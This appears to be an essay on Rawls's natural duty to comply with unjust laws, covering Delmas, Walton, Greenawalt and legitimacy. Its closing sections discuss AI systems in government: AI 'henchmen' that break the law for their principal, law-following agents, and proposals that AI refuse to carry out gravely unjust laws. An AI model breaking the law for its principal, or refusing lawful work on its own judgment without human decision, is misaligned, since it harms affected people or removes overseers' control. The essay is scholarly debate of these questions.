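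*Dark Mores*, a reply to Shelby, praises his book but raises two objections. It argues that Rawls restricted the scope of his theory in ways that pre-empt Shelby's attempt to extend it to race, and that the lopsided structure of a racist society undermines reciprocity as a norm. The second objection does little to weaken the claim that obligations lapse, since Shelby himself thinks they lapse where reciprocity has failed. It is more serious for the hope that reciprocity can guide people while the injustice continues, because white Mississippians could have practised it faithfully with each other while shutting out their Black neighbours.

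### Delmas and the duty to disobey

Delmas argues that the natural duty of justice can itself require people to break the law. When a journalist asked a white Freedom Rider why he felt responsible for taking part, he answered that it was "every American's responsibility", and Delmas thinks he was right. A review of her book *A Duty to Resist* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that philosophers have mostly asked whether people may disobey, while Thoreau, Gandhi and King often spoke of a duty to do so. *Political Responsibility and Resistance to Civil Government* (1996), a paper on Thoreau, had already recommended a broader idea of political responsibility that could support a duty to disobey.

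Delmas argues that four principles philosophers use to defend obedience can each also support resistance. The duty of justice is the important one for Rawls's theory. In a summary for The Page 99 Test (2018), a blog about books, she says that her chapter on it defends a duty to resist injustice even in basically legitimate states. Roughly, the argument is that people who go along with a seriously unjust law, or who do nothing, may help keep the injustice in place. Resistance can then serve justice better than compliance, and when it does, the duty that normally requires people to obey can require them to disobey.

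This view is closer to Rawls's than it may look, since he also recognises a duty to oppose injustice, though he says much more about when people have a right to disobey than about when they ought to.

Such a duty could seem to ask too much, since the Freedom Riders risked their lives. Delmas replies that people have some choice about when and how to resist, that other considerations can outweigh the duty, and that it does not demand heroic sacrifice. What someone must do also depends partly on their position. It seems reasonable to expect more of a white hotel owner in Jackson, who might have lost some customers by renting rooms to Black guests, than of a Black farm worker, who might have lost his job and his home by trying to register to vote.

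Rawls would probably expect less of both. He thinks people have a duty to help establish just arrangements only when this takes little sacrifice, and in Mississippi almost any effective resistance took more than that. His version of the duty therefore requires least of people where the injustice is worst, which counts in favour of Delmas's version.

Delmas's most disputed claim is about uncivil disobedience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* explains, Thoreau took "civil" to refer to relations between citizens and their civil government, but most people now connect it with civility, a kind of self-restraint. Delmas calls principled lawbreaking civil if it is public, non-evasive, nonviolent and broadly respectful. Uncivil disobedience is principled lawbreaking that is, for example, covert, violent or deliberately offensive. Her examples include leaks of secret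 documents, riots and attacks that shut down websites.

The case for covert disobedience is strong. Someone who hid a fugitive slave could not announce it, and few people now think she should have obeyed the law instead. Violence is much harder to defend on this basis. A critical review of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books takes her to say that Rawls's duty of justice may sometimes require rioting or even terrorism. The reviewer would find that result astonishing and sees no adequate explanation of how the duty could lead to it. The criticism seems fair. Even a duty to act against injustice does not permit every means, because people still have a natural duty not to injure others. Anyone who defends a riot has to show that it will help and that its victims can reasonably be asked to bear the harm.

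*Getting the duty to resist right* (2023) objects to Delmas's strategy of deriving a duty to disobey from the principles behind the duty to obey. The objection has some force against her use of fairness, because a principle that requires people to do their part in a fair scheme does not obviously require them to break the rules of an unfair one. The duty of justice is a better starting point, because it requires people to promote justice, and obedience is only one way to do that.

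### Rawls's reply

Rawls could accept most of what these critics say about Mississippi. He limits his theory to nearly just societies and doubts that permanent minorities are bound. He also sets aside civil disobedience as a way of transforming or overturning an unjust and corrupt system, because he sees "no difficulty about such action" (§55, p. 319). If any means are justified there, he says, nonviolent opposition surely is.

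*Disaggregating Political Authority* defends Rawls along these lines. It disagrees with the philosopher Robin Celikates, who says that Rawls allows civil disobedience only as a coordinated last resort against clear violations of basic liberties or fair equality of opportunity. These conditions apply only in a nearly just society, where justice normally requires obedience. Letting people break the law even there is rather radical, and the paper concludes that Rawls's theory is, if anything, too permissive.

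This is a good answer to the claim that Rawls told the victims of Jim Crow to obey, but it is less convincing about which societies he had in mind. Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) notes that when Rawls began writing on the subject in the 1960s, parts of the United States were openly and violently subordinating their Black population. It suggests that this injustice may have been less obvious to a white professor in Massachusetts than to poor Black people in the deep South.

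Rawls does not say in §55 that the United States was nearly just, but his note about King's letter suggests that he saw the civil rights movement as an example of his theory. If the country was not nearly just, the theory did not apply to the most famous campaign of civil disobedience in its history. If it was, a society can be nearly just while one of its states denies the vote to most Black citizens there. Rawls would presumably say that the country was not nearly just, and his own principles support that answer.

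In Jackson in 1961, a white teacher and a Black teacher might have paid the same tax on food. The white teacher could vote, expected fair treatment in court and had only ordinary complaints about the legislature. Judging by her own life, she could sincerely think that she lived in a nearly just society with a few bad laws, while the Black teacher could not. Rawls can say that the white teacher is mistaken, since the veil of ignorance requires her to consider the other teacher's position. But real citizens know their own positions when they judge. The people with the most power to change the laws were also the people to whom the society looked most nearly just, and a theory that asks citizens to decide for themselves whether their society is nearly just is exposed to that bias.

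The difficulty remains after reform. In *Confronting Injustice*, Lyons asks people who think American society is now reasonably just to say when it became so, given that children who are Black or poor still lack equal opportunity. The Commission on Civil Rights reported that nearly 60 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi had registered to vote by 1967. Suppose the Black teacher was one of them, and that in the same year the legislature passed a mildly unjust tax that fell on everyone alike. Rawls does not say whether the long-run count of each group's burdens starts again after a reform. If the count includes the years before 1965, her group had already borne far more than its share, and her duty to pay would remain doubtful for a long time. If it starts in 1965, she was in the same position as the white teacher, even though her group had been voting for only two years after seventy-five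 years without the vote.

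## How just a society must be before its unjust laws bind

Rawls assumes a nearly just society throughout §53, but he never says exactly what that means, and his wording shifts. On page 308 he asks for a basic structure that is "reasonably just, as estimated by what the current state of things allows", a standard relative to what the society could achieve. On page 310 he postulates a constitutional regime "more or less satisfying the principles of justice", which depends on how close the society comes to justice. He seems to want both on page 309, when he describes a society as nearly just once we make "due allowance" for what it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances.

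Suppose a poor country ended military rule five years ago. It holds honest elections and has a free press. But its new constitution gave army officers a fifth of the seats in the legislature to get the generals to leave quietly. Villagers wait years for a trial because the state can pay only a few judges, and most of their children leave school at ten. Nobody has a credible plan for doing better soon, because the treasury is empty and the generals would seize power again if anyone tried to take away the army's seats.

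This country is arguably as just as it is reasonable to expect. But it is not close to the principles of justice, since an officer has far more political power than a villager, and the villager's daughter has nothing like a fair chance in life. If the legislature passes an unjust food tax, people normally have a duty to pay it under the relative standard, but Rawls's argument gives them no such duty under the standard of closeness.

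Rawls closes part of this gap by requiring less of poor countries. The American legal scholar Kent Greenawalt (1985), in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, points out that the principles apply in full only to societies that can meet people's basic wants, and that liberty might not have priority at an earlier stage of development. Poverty may therefore excuse the shortage of schools and judges, but it doesn't excuse the officers' seats, which exist because the officers have guns.

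A society can also be close to the principles of justice and still be less just than one could reasonably expect. Suppose the governing party of a rich, old democracy has recently redrawn the electoral districts in its own favour. The country may still be closer to the principles than almost any other in history, but it could undo the change next week, so it falls short of what one could reasonably expect.

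The text gives some support to the relative standard. Rawls puts "as just as it is reasonable to expect" into the duty of justice itself. He introduces near justice only as an assumption for discussing civil disobedience, and calls it an "admittedly special case". He says people normally have a duty to comply with unjust laws "in a situation of near justice anyway" (p. 310) and "in a state of near justice at least" (p. 312). "Anyway" and "at least" suggest that he had not ruled out such a duty in less just places. But his argument for the duty relies on a just constitution with fair majority rule. Someone who thinks the villagers have to pay the food tax must explain why they should accept the mistakes of a majority that includes officers nobody elected.

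### The two principles or the society's own standard

Another question is which standard of justice a nearly just society must come close to meeting. Sumner (1977), in *Rawls and the Contract Theory of Civil Disobedience*, takes Rawls to mean that the majority must share some reasonable conception of justice, which need not be Rawls's own. But he says in a note that he is not entirely sure of this reading. He thinks Rawls may have meant, more strongly, that a nearly just society meets Rawls's two principles of justice reasonably well and that its majority accepts them.

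Sumner points out that the stronger reading has an odd consequence. Civil disobedience appeals to the majority's conception of justice, so if that conception must consist of Rawls's two principles, people can commit civil disobedience only in the name of those principles. A utilitarian who blocked a road to protest against waste in the health service would not count as committing it.

Simmons describes Rawls's near-just societies as constitutional democracies that are mostly well-ordered by Rawls's own principles, and the wording on page 310 supports him. But it seems best to separate whether a society satisfies those principles from whether its citizens accept them. Shared beliefs alone cannot be the measure of how just a society is. Otherwise, a country that sent miners' children to work in the mines would be perfectly just if everyone there thought the children belonged in them. A society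 can also satisfy the two principles fairly well even if its citizens have never heard of them or prefer another theory.

A democracy might protect the basic liberties and run good schools, but set its taxes to maximize total income, whatever happens to the poorest. Rawls is willing to live with citizens who are loose utilitarians of this kind, so he would probably count the country as nearly just even though it ignores the difference principle. If its legislature abolishes a wage subsidy for the lowest paid because spending the money elsewhere would raise total income more, the law may be unjust by Rawls's two principles but just by the country's own standard. The lowest paid would normally have to comply, and they would have very little to appeal to if they protested.

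### Walton's proposal

Walton finds it surprising that philosophers often make a duty to obey depend on justice but seldom say how much justice it requires. The answers could differ widely. He notes that Dudley Knowles thinks Rawls's argument works only for perfectly just states, which would mean it works for no actual state. Rawls does not explain why the standard should be "reasonably just" rather than something lower or higher.

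Walton suggests that institutions are just enough when, in the circumstances, keeping them is more likely to promote justice than replacing or abolishing them. If so, people have a duty to obey the law. If replacing or abolishing them is more likely to promote justice, the duty to obey lapses, and only the duty to help set up something better remains. Any fact that affects the likely results is relevant, including what other people believe about justice and how they will behave.

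Walton calls this answer Humean, after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who also judged governments by the probable effects of keeping or replacing them. Hume thought governments could not survive without "exact obedience" and that revolutions almost always made things worse, but Walton accepts neither claim. He is also not a utilitarian, because the consequences he cares about are consequences for justice.

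A dictatorship with a worse rival is a hard case for Walton's test. Suppose a dictator jails his critics and forbids a religious minority to own land. The only group strong enough to replace him is a militia that has promised to kill the minority. If he falls, the militia takes over, and if the country has no government, the militia can do as it likes. Keeping the dictator is therefore more likely to promote justice than either alternative. Walton's test seems to imply that people have a duty to obey him, and that members of the minority have a duty not to own land.

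Walton considers a similar objection, about a wicked regime that suppresses opposition so effectively that nobody can realistically replace it. He replies that if keeping a regime is not likely to promote justice at all, keeping it cannot be more likely to promote justice than replacing it. This answers the objection for a regime that does only harm. But the dictator does some good, since his courts enforce contracts and his police hold off the militia.

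The result of the test depends on what "promote" means. If it means making a society more just than it is now, the dictator fails, but so does an admirable democracy with no prospect of improving. If it includes preserving whatever justice a society already has, both pass.

Walton also allows that people might judge institutions separately and conclude that they should keep the courts but replace the land office. This can help, but not if the officials who enforce the land law are also the ones fighting the militia.

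The larger problem is that people can have a reason not to overthrow a government without having a reason to obey it. A farmer from the minority may be right to hope that the dictator survives, and may even fight for him against the militia, while illegally buying a field through a friend. Walton cannot say that the purchase endangers the state, because he rejects Hume's view that every act of disobedience endangers it.

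His test can also be too strict for good institutions. Suppose a well-run democracy will hold a referendum next month on a fairer voting system. Replacing the present system is likely to promote justice, but it would be strange if everybody's duty to obey the election laws lapsed until the vote. Presumably "replacing" has to mean replacing unlawfully. Walton doesn't add this qualification, although he accepts that in some circumstances institutions might have to be more than reasonably just.

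He thinks the proposal could perhaps be called Rawlsian, and one of Sumner's notes supports this. Sumner finds an ambiguity in Rawls's statement that we "normally have a duty" to comply with unjust laws. It could mean that the duty always applies but is sometimes outweighed, or that it applies only most of the time. Sumner thinks the second reading gives Rawls an analogue of act utilitarianism, the view that each act should have the best possible consequences, with justice in place of happiness. Walton's test would fit such a theory quite well.

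But the passage from Rawls that Walton relies on most counts against him. In a lecture on John Locke, Rawls says there may be a right to resist "an illegitimate and sufficiently unjust regime" if resistance is likely enough to succeed and to put a legitimate regime in its place without great loss of innocent life. The regime in this passage is already illegitimate, whatever the odds of success. Walton uses those odds to settle whether people must obey the regime, when in Rawls they help to settle whether people may resist it. The dictator's subjects show why these are different questions.

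### Why Greenawalt draws no line

Greenawalt made a similar comparison before Walton, in 1985. He imagines two societies that fall equally far short of ideal justice. In society A, historical conflicts and class resentments mean that the existing institutions are about the best anyone can achieve. In society B, the institutions used to be much better and have declined sharply, but the decline can be reversed. He thinks the natural duty to support existing arrangements might apply in A but not in B. The country with the generals is a case of A, and the one with the redrawn districts is a mild case of B.

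Greenawalt also argues that a regime's justice does not sharply separate laws that bind from laws that don't, mainly because laws serve different purposes. Traffic laws and laws against assault coordinate people and restrain them from hurting each other, while a ban on listening to foreign broadcasts mostly keeps the government in power. He points out that most of Germany's criminal and civil law did not change radically under Hitler or under Allied occupation, and he would find it surprising if people's moral duties under those laws had lapsed whenever power changed hands. Only the government actually in control can decide which side of the road people drive on. If it does so fairly, people have reason to comply even if the government is bad.

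People have no such duty to keep an unjust regime in power, but Greenawalt thinks the likely alternatives matter here too. He agrees that any government is better than anarchy, but denies that citizens must therefore support even a very bad one. He says a modern society cannot remain without a government for long, so the fair comparison is with the other governments it might realistically have. This usefully corrects Walton's "or none", since almost any regime could be better than no government. If the only likely successor is worse, Greenawalt counts that as a strong reason to support the present government.

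Some laws serve both just and unjust ends, such as an income tax that pays for hospitals and the secret police. Greenawalt points out that a citizen can't avoid funding the police by paying only the hospitals' share, because the treasury may divide the smaller payment in the same proportions as the full one. He suggests that the citizen could instead pay nothing and give the money to organisations that do the useful work, though few tax offices would accept the donation in place of the tax.

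The duty may also vary from person to person under the same government. Greenawalt thinks it could be weaker for people who are regularly disadvantaged by a society's injustices, and gives Native Americans as a possible example. A single judgment about whether the United States is just enough for its unjust laws to bind would miss such differences.

John Finnis, a defender of the natural law tradition, holds that unjust laws "simply fail, of themselves, to create any moral obligation", although he accepts that people may have other moral reasons to comply. Greenawalt does not draw such a sharp line between just and unjust laws. He thinks a clearly unjust law in a fairly just society brings two duties into conflict, one to support just institutions and one not to support injustice, and that these roughly cancel out. The citizen then has to consider whether obeying would do more to support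 the institutions or the injustice. When she is unsure whether the law is unjust, Greenawalt is more inclined to let the ordinary duty to obey stand without such calculations.

Just laws don't always bind either, in his view. If the speed limit is 55 miles an hour but legislators and police expect officers to stop only people driving faster than 65, he finds it implausible that someone driving at 58 breaches a moral duty. A law can also be as well drafted as possible and still produce an unjust result in a particular case. So people have a duty to obey some just laws and some unjust ones, but not all laws of either kind, or at least not every application of them.

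This gives more believable results for the dictator's subjects than Walton's test does. They should obey his laws against assault. The land law coordinates people, but that doesn't oblige them to obey it, because it distributes its burdens unfairly. The militia gives them a reason to be careful about bringing him down, but that is not a reason to stay off the land.

Greenawalt's argument does not show that Rawls was wrong to assume near justice. As Greenawalt says, Rawls's ground for the duty is narrower than the necessity of government or the common good, so the two positions may be compatible. A dictator's subject can owe obedience to the traffic laws without owing the dictator what citizens of a democracy owe to majority rule. Greenawalt would also apply the duty of justice to the fair parts of an oppressive system, such as honestly run criminal courts. Rawls's wording allows this, since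 the duty is to support just institutions and a court is an institution. But the argument from majority rule would still not apply to the dictator's decrees.

### Legitimacy in the later Rawls

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls gave more weight to the fact that people in a free society will keep disagreeing about religion and moral philosophy, even when they are all reasonable. He could not expect everyone to accept any one comprehensive theory, including his own, so he proposed a liberal principle of legitimacy. Roughly, political power is proper when it follows a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse".

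Rawls said more about legitimacy in his "Reply to Habermas" (1995), an answer to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Legitimate, but unjust. Just, but illegitimate* (Langvatn 2016) collects his remarks from that reply. Rawls calls legitimacy "a weaker idea than justice", and it allows some injustice. A law is legitimate if an authorised body made it by a recognised procedure, and if neither the procedure nor the result is too unjust.

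If a properly elected legislature passes the unjust food tax in the regular way, the tax can be legitimate. If the same legislature votes by the same procedure to let landlords enslave tenants who fall behind with the rent, that law is illegitimate however large the majority. A just measure can also lack legitimacy. If a finance minister who has no power to abolish the food tax does so by decree, the result may be just, but nobody has to recognise it as law.

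On Langvatn's reading, people generally have a moral obligation to accept legitimate laws, though other considerations can outweigh it. This is very close to the conclusion of §53. Walton reports that the philosopher Paul Weithman thinks Rawls does not explicitly discuss political obligation in his work on political liberalism because he means only to restate the argument from natural duty in terms of legitimacy. "Reasonably just" institutions would then be legitimate ones.

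Walton doubts that we can be sure of this. He thinks Rawls could have meant that legitimacy supports a duty to obey without relying on the natural duty of justice. Rawls might even have thought that legitimacy had no bearing on the duty to obey, although Walton finds that unlikely, given the moral force Rawls ascribes to legitimate law.

Rawls wrote too little to settle the matter. Song says in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy* that Rawls does little to develop or explain the principle, and Langvatn quotes Weithman himself as calling Rawls's remarks on legitimacy "maddeningly brief and vague". Weithman's reading is therefore a conjecture about what Rawls did not say.

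The conjecture is more plausible for some of Rawls's texts than for others. Langvatn finds three successive conceptions of legitimacy in his work, though she warns that separating them simplifies somewhat. In *A Theory of Justice*, a constitution is legitimate if it comes close enough to the one that delegates guided by the two principles would choose. Rawls does not say how close it must come. The first edition of *Political Liberalism* keeps these principles as the standard but presents them as a political view that people with different religions and philosophies could each accept. In both books, legitimacy seems to be near justice plus a requirement that the right people made the law in the right way.

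In his last writings on the subject, Rawls accepted that reasonable citizens also disagree about political justice, so he could no longer define "sufficiently just" as closeness to his two principles or to any other single conception. He turned instead to the criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who exercise political power to sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and to reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept them. The criterion applies both to the constitution and to particular laws. Langvatn thinks citizens who argue in this way over time can come to see their constitution as just enough to bind them, even if they would have preferred a different one.

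Suppose a departing colonial governor leaves a constitution that satisfies the two principles almost perfectly but that nobody in the country helped write. The country may be nearly just from its first day by the standard of *A Theory of Justice*, but by Rawls's late standard its legitimacy is doubtful until citizens have had a chance to argue about the constitution and change it. So Weithman's reading fits Rawls's 1993 view fairly well, but Rawls replaced the earlier standard in his late work.

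Neither version specifies how much injustice is too much. "Grossly unjust" is no more precise than "nearly just", so someone deciding whether a particular tax is too unjust to be legitimate has to make much the same judgment with either one.

Rawls also came to think that some non-liberal societies can impose moral duties on their members. In *The Law of Peoples* he describes "decent" peoples, which respect basic human rights and give their members a substantial role in political decisions, for example through associations and groups. As Walton notes, Rawls says that their legal systems impose "bona fide moral duties and obligations". He refers to the legal philosopher Philip Soper for this claim rather than deriving it from the natural duty of justice. According to Greenawalt, Soper thinks people owe respect to officials who try in good faith to govern in everyone's interest. By itself this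 is a very low threshold, and Greenawalt, writing in 1985, thought that South Africa and the Soviet Union might quite possibly meet it. Rawls's requirement of human rights would presumably exclude both.

### Facts and judges

Someone who wanted to use any of these thresholds would need to know different things, and would have to rely on different people's judgment.

| Threshold | Facts one would need | Whose judgment it relies on |
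|---|---|---|
| Close to the two principles | Who has which liberties and opportunities, and whether the poorest could be better off under other rules | Each citizen's, with economists' help on the last point |
| As just as it is reasonable to expect | The same facts, plus which reforms were possible and why they did not happen | People who know the country's history, including politicians with an interest in saying that nothing more was possible |
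| Walton's comparison | Who would take over, how others would react and how many people would suffer | Anyone able to forecast a change of regime |
| Greenawalt's case-by-case approach | What each law is for, who bears its burdens and what disobedience would do | The person deciding whether to obey |
| Rawls's late idea of legitimacy | Who made the law, by what procedure and for what reasons | Citizens generally, through public argument over many years |

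Rawls's readers disagree about whether he thought American society was close enough to the two principles for its citizens to have a duty to obey the law. Greenawalt infers from *A Theory of Justice* that Rawls thought citizens of modern liberal democracies had the natural duty. Walton, relying on the historian Katrina Forrester, says that Rawls did not regard American society as reasonably just when he wrote the book, and so denied that Americans had a moral obligation to obey the law. In his 1964 essay, Rawls had assumed that they did.

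Walton admits that his test demands a lot of people, but says that political decisions always do. That is a fair reply, but his test conflicts with Rawls's hope that a natural duty would spare citizens from wondering whether their neighbours were bound, because a threshold that depends on forecasts brings that uncertainty back. In the country with the generals, one shopkeeper may think that the army would accept a fairer constitution if people pushed for it, while the shopkeeper next door expects it to open fire. They could disagree about whether they must collect the food tax, and neither would know what the other had decided. Cruder signs, such as honest elections and courts that sometimes rule against the government, would misclassify some countries, but both shopkeepers could see them.

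## Views on whether AI systems should carry out unjust laws

Rawls wrote about human citizens and human officials. A tax office could now give much of the officials' work to an AI system, which would find the households that owe the food tax, calculate what each one owes and order bailiffs to seize goods from those that haven't paid. Such a system would be an executing AI, meaning one that carries out decisions made by a legislature, agency or other collective body. Some legal scholars think governments need not settle whether a machine can owe anyone a duty of justice, because they can require companies to build AI systems that obey the law either way.

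### Whether an AI system could owe duties of justice

The natural duty of justice binds persons, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle be a person. They start from *Political Liberalism*, where Rawls says that having two moral powers is necessary and sufficient for counting as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, or a view of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine that felt nothing could have both. Most other philosophers who ask whether AI systems matter morally focus on whether they are sentient.

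One could add sentience as a third requirement for personhood. An objection is that Rawls meant his conception of the person to be political, so it can't depend on contested claims about the mind or the soul. Any claim about what it takes to be sentient is heavily contested.

They don't think current AI systems have the two powers. They doubt that the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots could ever have these powers by itself, or that the memory and tools engineers now build around it are enough. They also don't expect the powers to appear by accident as models improve, so somebody would probably have to design a system to have them. The system would also have to last, because Rawls attributes the powers to people who exercise them over a complete life. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could perhaps have feelings, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.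 They think the system would need roughly the general competence of an ordinary human, not superintelligence.

If they are right, the tax office's system has no natural duty to collect the food tax and does not wrong its fellow citizens if it stops. A later system might be different, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to that possibility. We could add sentience to Rawls's conception after all, give up the conception (which Lazar briefly defended in earlier work), treat artificial persons exactly like human ones, or accept them as persons but rethink what all persons owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they would cooperate.

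This leaves open whether an artificial person would have to comply with unjust laws. If we have to rethink what persons owe each other, that includes the duty to put up with a majority's mistakes. A system with a sense of justice could also judge for itself that the food tax was unjust, which would give it a ground for conscientious refusal that no present machine has.

Using Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument to extend Rawls's duty to machines raises a further difficulty. Rawls argues for the natural duty in *A Theory of Justice*, and they say in a note that they expect at least some of their arguments to fail on that book's account. Their arguments often rely on the political character of his later conception, which the earlier book lacks. The two books differ little on the capacities themselves, since Rawls already says in §77 (p. 442) that moral persons are capable of a conception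 of their good and of a sense of justice. But nothing in *A Theory of Justice* rules out a contested theory of the mind, so a critic can argue that only beings with feelings can have these capacities. Rawls's account of how children acquire a sense of justice (§§70–72) gives the critic some support, because it relies on love for their parents, trust in their companions and a liability to guilt. A machine that felt nothing could not acquire a sense of justice in that way, though this doesn't show that there is no other way.

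### Building AI agents to obey the law

Proposals to make AI systems obey the law avoid these questions about personhood. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in the *Fordham Law Review*, discusses AI agents, defined as systems that can do any computer-based task as competently as a human expert. No such system existed when they wrote, but several companies were trying to build one. Designers would have to decide what such a system should do when the person it works for orders it to break the law.

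O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an AI that would break the law whenever this served its principal (the person or body it acts for) and it expected to get away with it. A law-following AI would be loyal to its principal only within the law, and would refuse illegal actions even under direct orders. They compare the henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. They contrast him with someone who accepts the law as a standard for his own conduct, which H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. They think designers can make an AI agent behave as if it held this view, but don't claim that it can really hold it.

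They also propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights or treating them as legal persons. They argue that such agents can understand laws, reason about them and try to comply, so the law should require them to. These would be legal duties only, and a legislature could create them even if the agents had no moral standing.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report objections to the proposal from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Some worried that treating AI systems as bearers of duties would distract attention from the companies that build them. Others thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a court cannot fairly decide whether an agent broke the law unless the agent can, for example, have a lawyer and appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues concede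 that the second objection seems correct, but suggest that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner for a disrespectful remark by forging a doctor's note that stops the man's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the system, because the statute applies only to a "person". In a state with strong immunity he cannot sue the state either, so he gets no compensation.

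O'Keefe and colleagues are also concerned about tyranny. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI henchmen did those jobs, he would no longer need human consent. The researchers doubt that governments should therefore avoid AI agents altogether, because citizens would lose the benefits of better administration, regulators may need AI to oversee other AI, and governments may have to keep up with foreign competitors. They would prefer to let governments use agents that refuse unlawful orders.

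### Lawful orders to do unjust things

An order to collect the unjust food tax is lawful, unlike the warden's order. O'Keefe and colleagues say little about laws of this kind. They admit in a footnote that the law can make immoral acts compulsory, and observe that everyone can think of a tax-funded programme they believe is immoral to support. They also doubt that AI agents should obey every law perfectly. They care far more that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. They support the claim that nobody expects perfect compliance by citing Greenawalt's paper on the natural duty.

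The workshop did not discuss unjust laws as such either. The closest topic was perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law. According to the proceedings, some laws are choices about how to divide benefits between groups such as consumers and corporations, and anyone who builds law-following agents must be comfortable with "the automatic, large-scale execution of such choices". A human collector of the food tax might leave the poorest street until last or lose a widow's file, which would make the tax somewhat less harsh in practice than on paper. A system that collected every penny would remove this relief.

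The main argument for giving law such a large role rests on legitimacy. If an AI system has to follow something besides its user's wishes, the usual alternative is a set of values chosen by the company that made it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the dispute in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse German soldiers when users asked for pictures of soldiers from 1943. Many people concluded that a few employees were imposing their politics on everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. Law also has recognised texts, fairly clear rules and courts to settle disputes over their meaning, and ethics has nothing comparable.

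This is a good argument against letting a company decide whether people pay their taxes. But it shows only that law is a better source of constraints than a developer's opinions. Some laws could still be too unjust for anyone to carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues don't deny this. They say that law need not be the only constraint on AI agents beyond their principals' wishes, and that agents may also reason about morality.

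A law-following agent would collect the food tax mainly out of loyalty to the tax office. Its commitment to the law requires it to refuse illegal orders, but declining to seize a family's furniture is not usually illegal. Designers could therefore add a rule against carrying out gravely unjust orders without making the agent any less law-following. This would change if the law imposed duties on AI agents directly, as the article proposes. A legislature could then require every agent in the tax office to collect the tax, and an agent that refused would break the law.

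In Mississippi under Jim Crow, a law-following AI system might have prevented some injustices, but it would have carried out others. In 1961, a police system of this kind would have had legal grounds for refusing to enforce segregation on interstate buses, because the Supreme Court had already ruled against such segregation. A voter registration system that applied the same standard to everyone in the reading test would probably have registered more Black voters than the white registrars did, but it would still have turned away everyone who hadn't paid the poll tax. In 1900, four years after the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages, a law-following system would have assigned passengers to carriages by race without exception.

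The argument about dictators has a similar limit, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law and then give the order. Human officials sometimes refuse even lawful orders because they find them repugnant. The proceedings mention "innate personal morality" among the restraints that an AI agent built only to do what its principal intends would lack. Law-following would make up for some of what governments would lose if they replaced their staff with machines, but not for the loss of officials' personal morality.

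### Refusing to carry out grave injustice

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems should carry out unjust laws. They survey research on "legal alignment", the design of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They treat obeying the law as necessary but not enough for safe and ethical AI. O'Keefe and Lazar are among the coauthors, so the survey does not represent a rival school.

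They argue that a robustly aligned AI system will clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that takes too much from most of the population but whose legality nobody has challenged, or a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to challenge it effectively through the democratic process. They leave open whether an AI system should comply in these two cases, but point out that AI systems might magnify the biases in existing law.

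Kolt and colleagues warn that if designers let AI systems choose which laws to follow, the law could become less certain, people could lose equality before it, and the rule of law could erode over time. They acknowledge that this problem is not new, since prosecutors already decide which cases to pursue and judges can strike laws down. But they cite Rawls to argue that strict compliance may sometimes be unjust or harmful, and they think AI systems that never resisted the law could create worse problems than those that sometimes did.

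Few people would dispute their answer about genocide. It is less clear what makes the other cases different, because they give examples of laws that AI systems should refuse to carry out but no test for recognising such laws. People agree that Mississippi's railway law was racially discriminatory, but they disagree sharply about whether the same is true of laws that require voters to show identification or reserve university places for disadvantaged groups. Somebody has to decide which of these laws an AI system will refuse to carry out. If the developer decides, the system's refusals will reflect the company's values, which the appeal to law was supposed to prevent.

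One response they suggest is to align AI systems with the universal human rights in international law, even where a country's own laws violate them. An advantage is that the developer did not write the treaties and anyone can read them. This works well for slavery and genocide, which international law plainly prohibits, but less well for the food tax. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes food in the right to an adequate standard of living, so a tax that left people hungry might violate it, but one that only took more from the poor than justice allows probably would not.

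How serious the danger to the rule of law is depends on how the system refuses. A short published list of laws that no government agent will carry out would work rather like a constitutional limit, since everyone could know it in advance and it would apply to everyone equally. The warning applies mainly to a system that judges the justice of each law whenever a case comes up. One family might then lose its furniture while the family next door kept theirs, and neither could have predicted it. However, a fixed list that covers slavery can't easily cover the slow accumulation of bad tax laws against one group.

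Applied to the same orders, these approaches give different results:

| Order to the executing AI | AI henchman | Law-following AI | Legal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister orders it to seize goods that the tax law protects | Obeys if it expects to get away with it | Refuses | Refuses |
| The tax office orders a lawful seizure under the unjust food tax | Obeys | Obeys, unless designers add a further constraint | Open, at least if the tax mainly burdens a disempowered minority |
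| A court orders it to hand tenants over to their landlords under a valid slavery law | Obeys | Has no legal ground to refuse if the constitution allows the law | Refuses |

### What the developers' documents ask for

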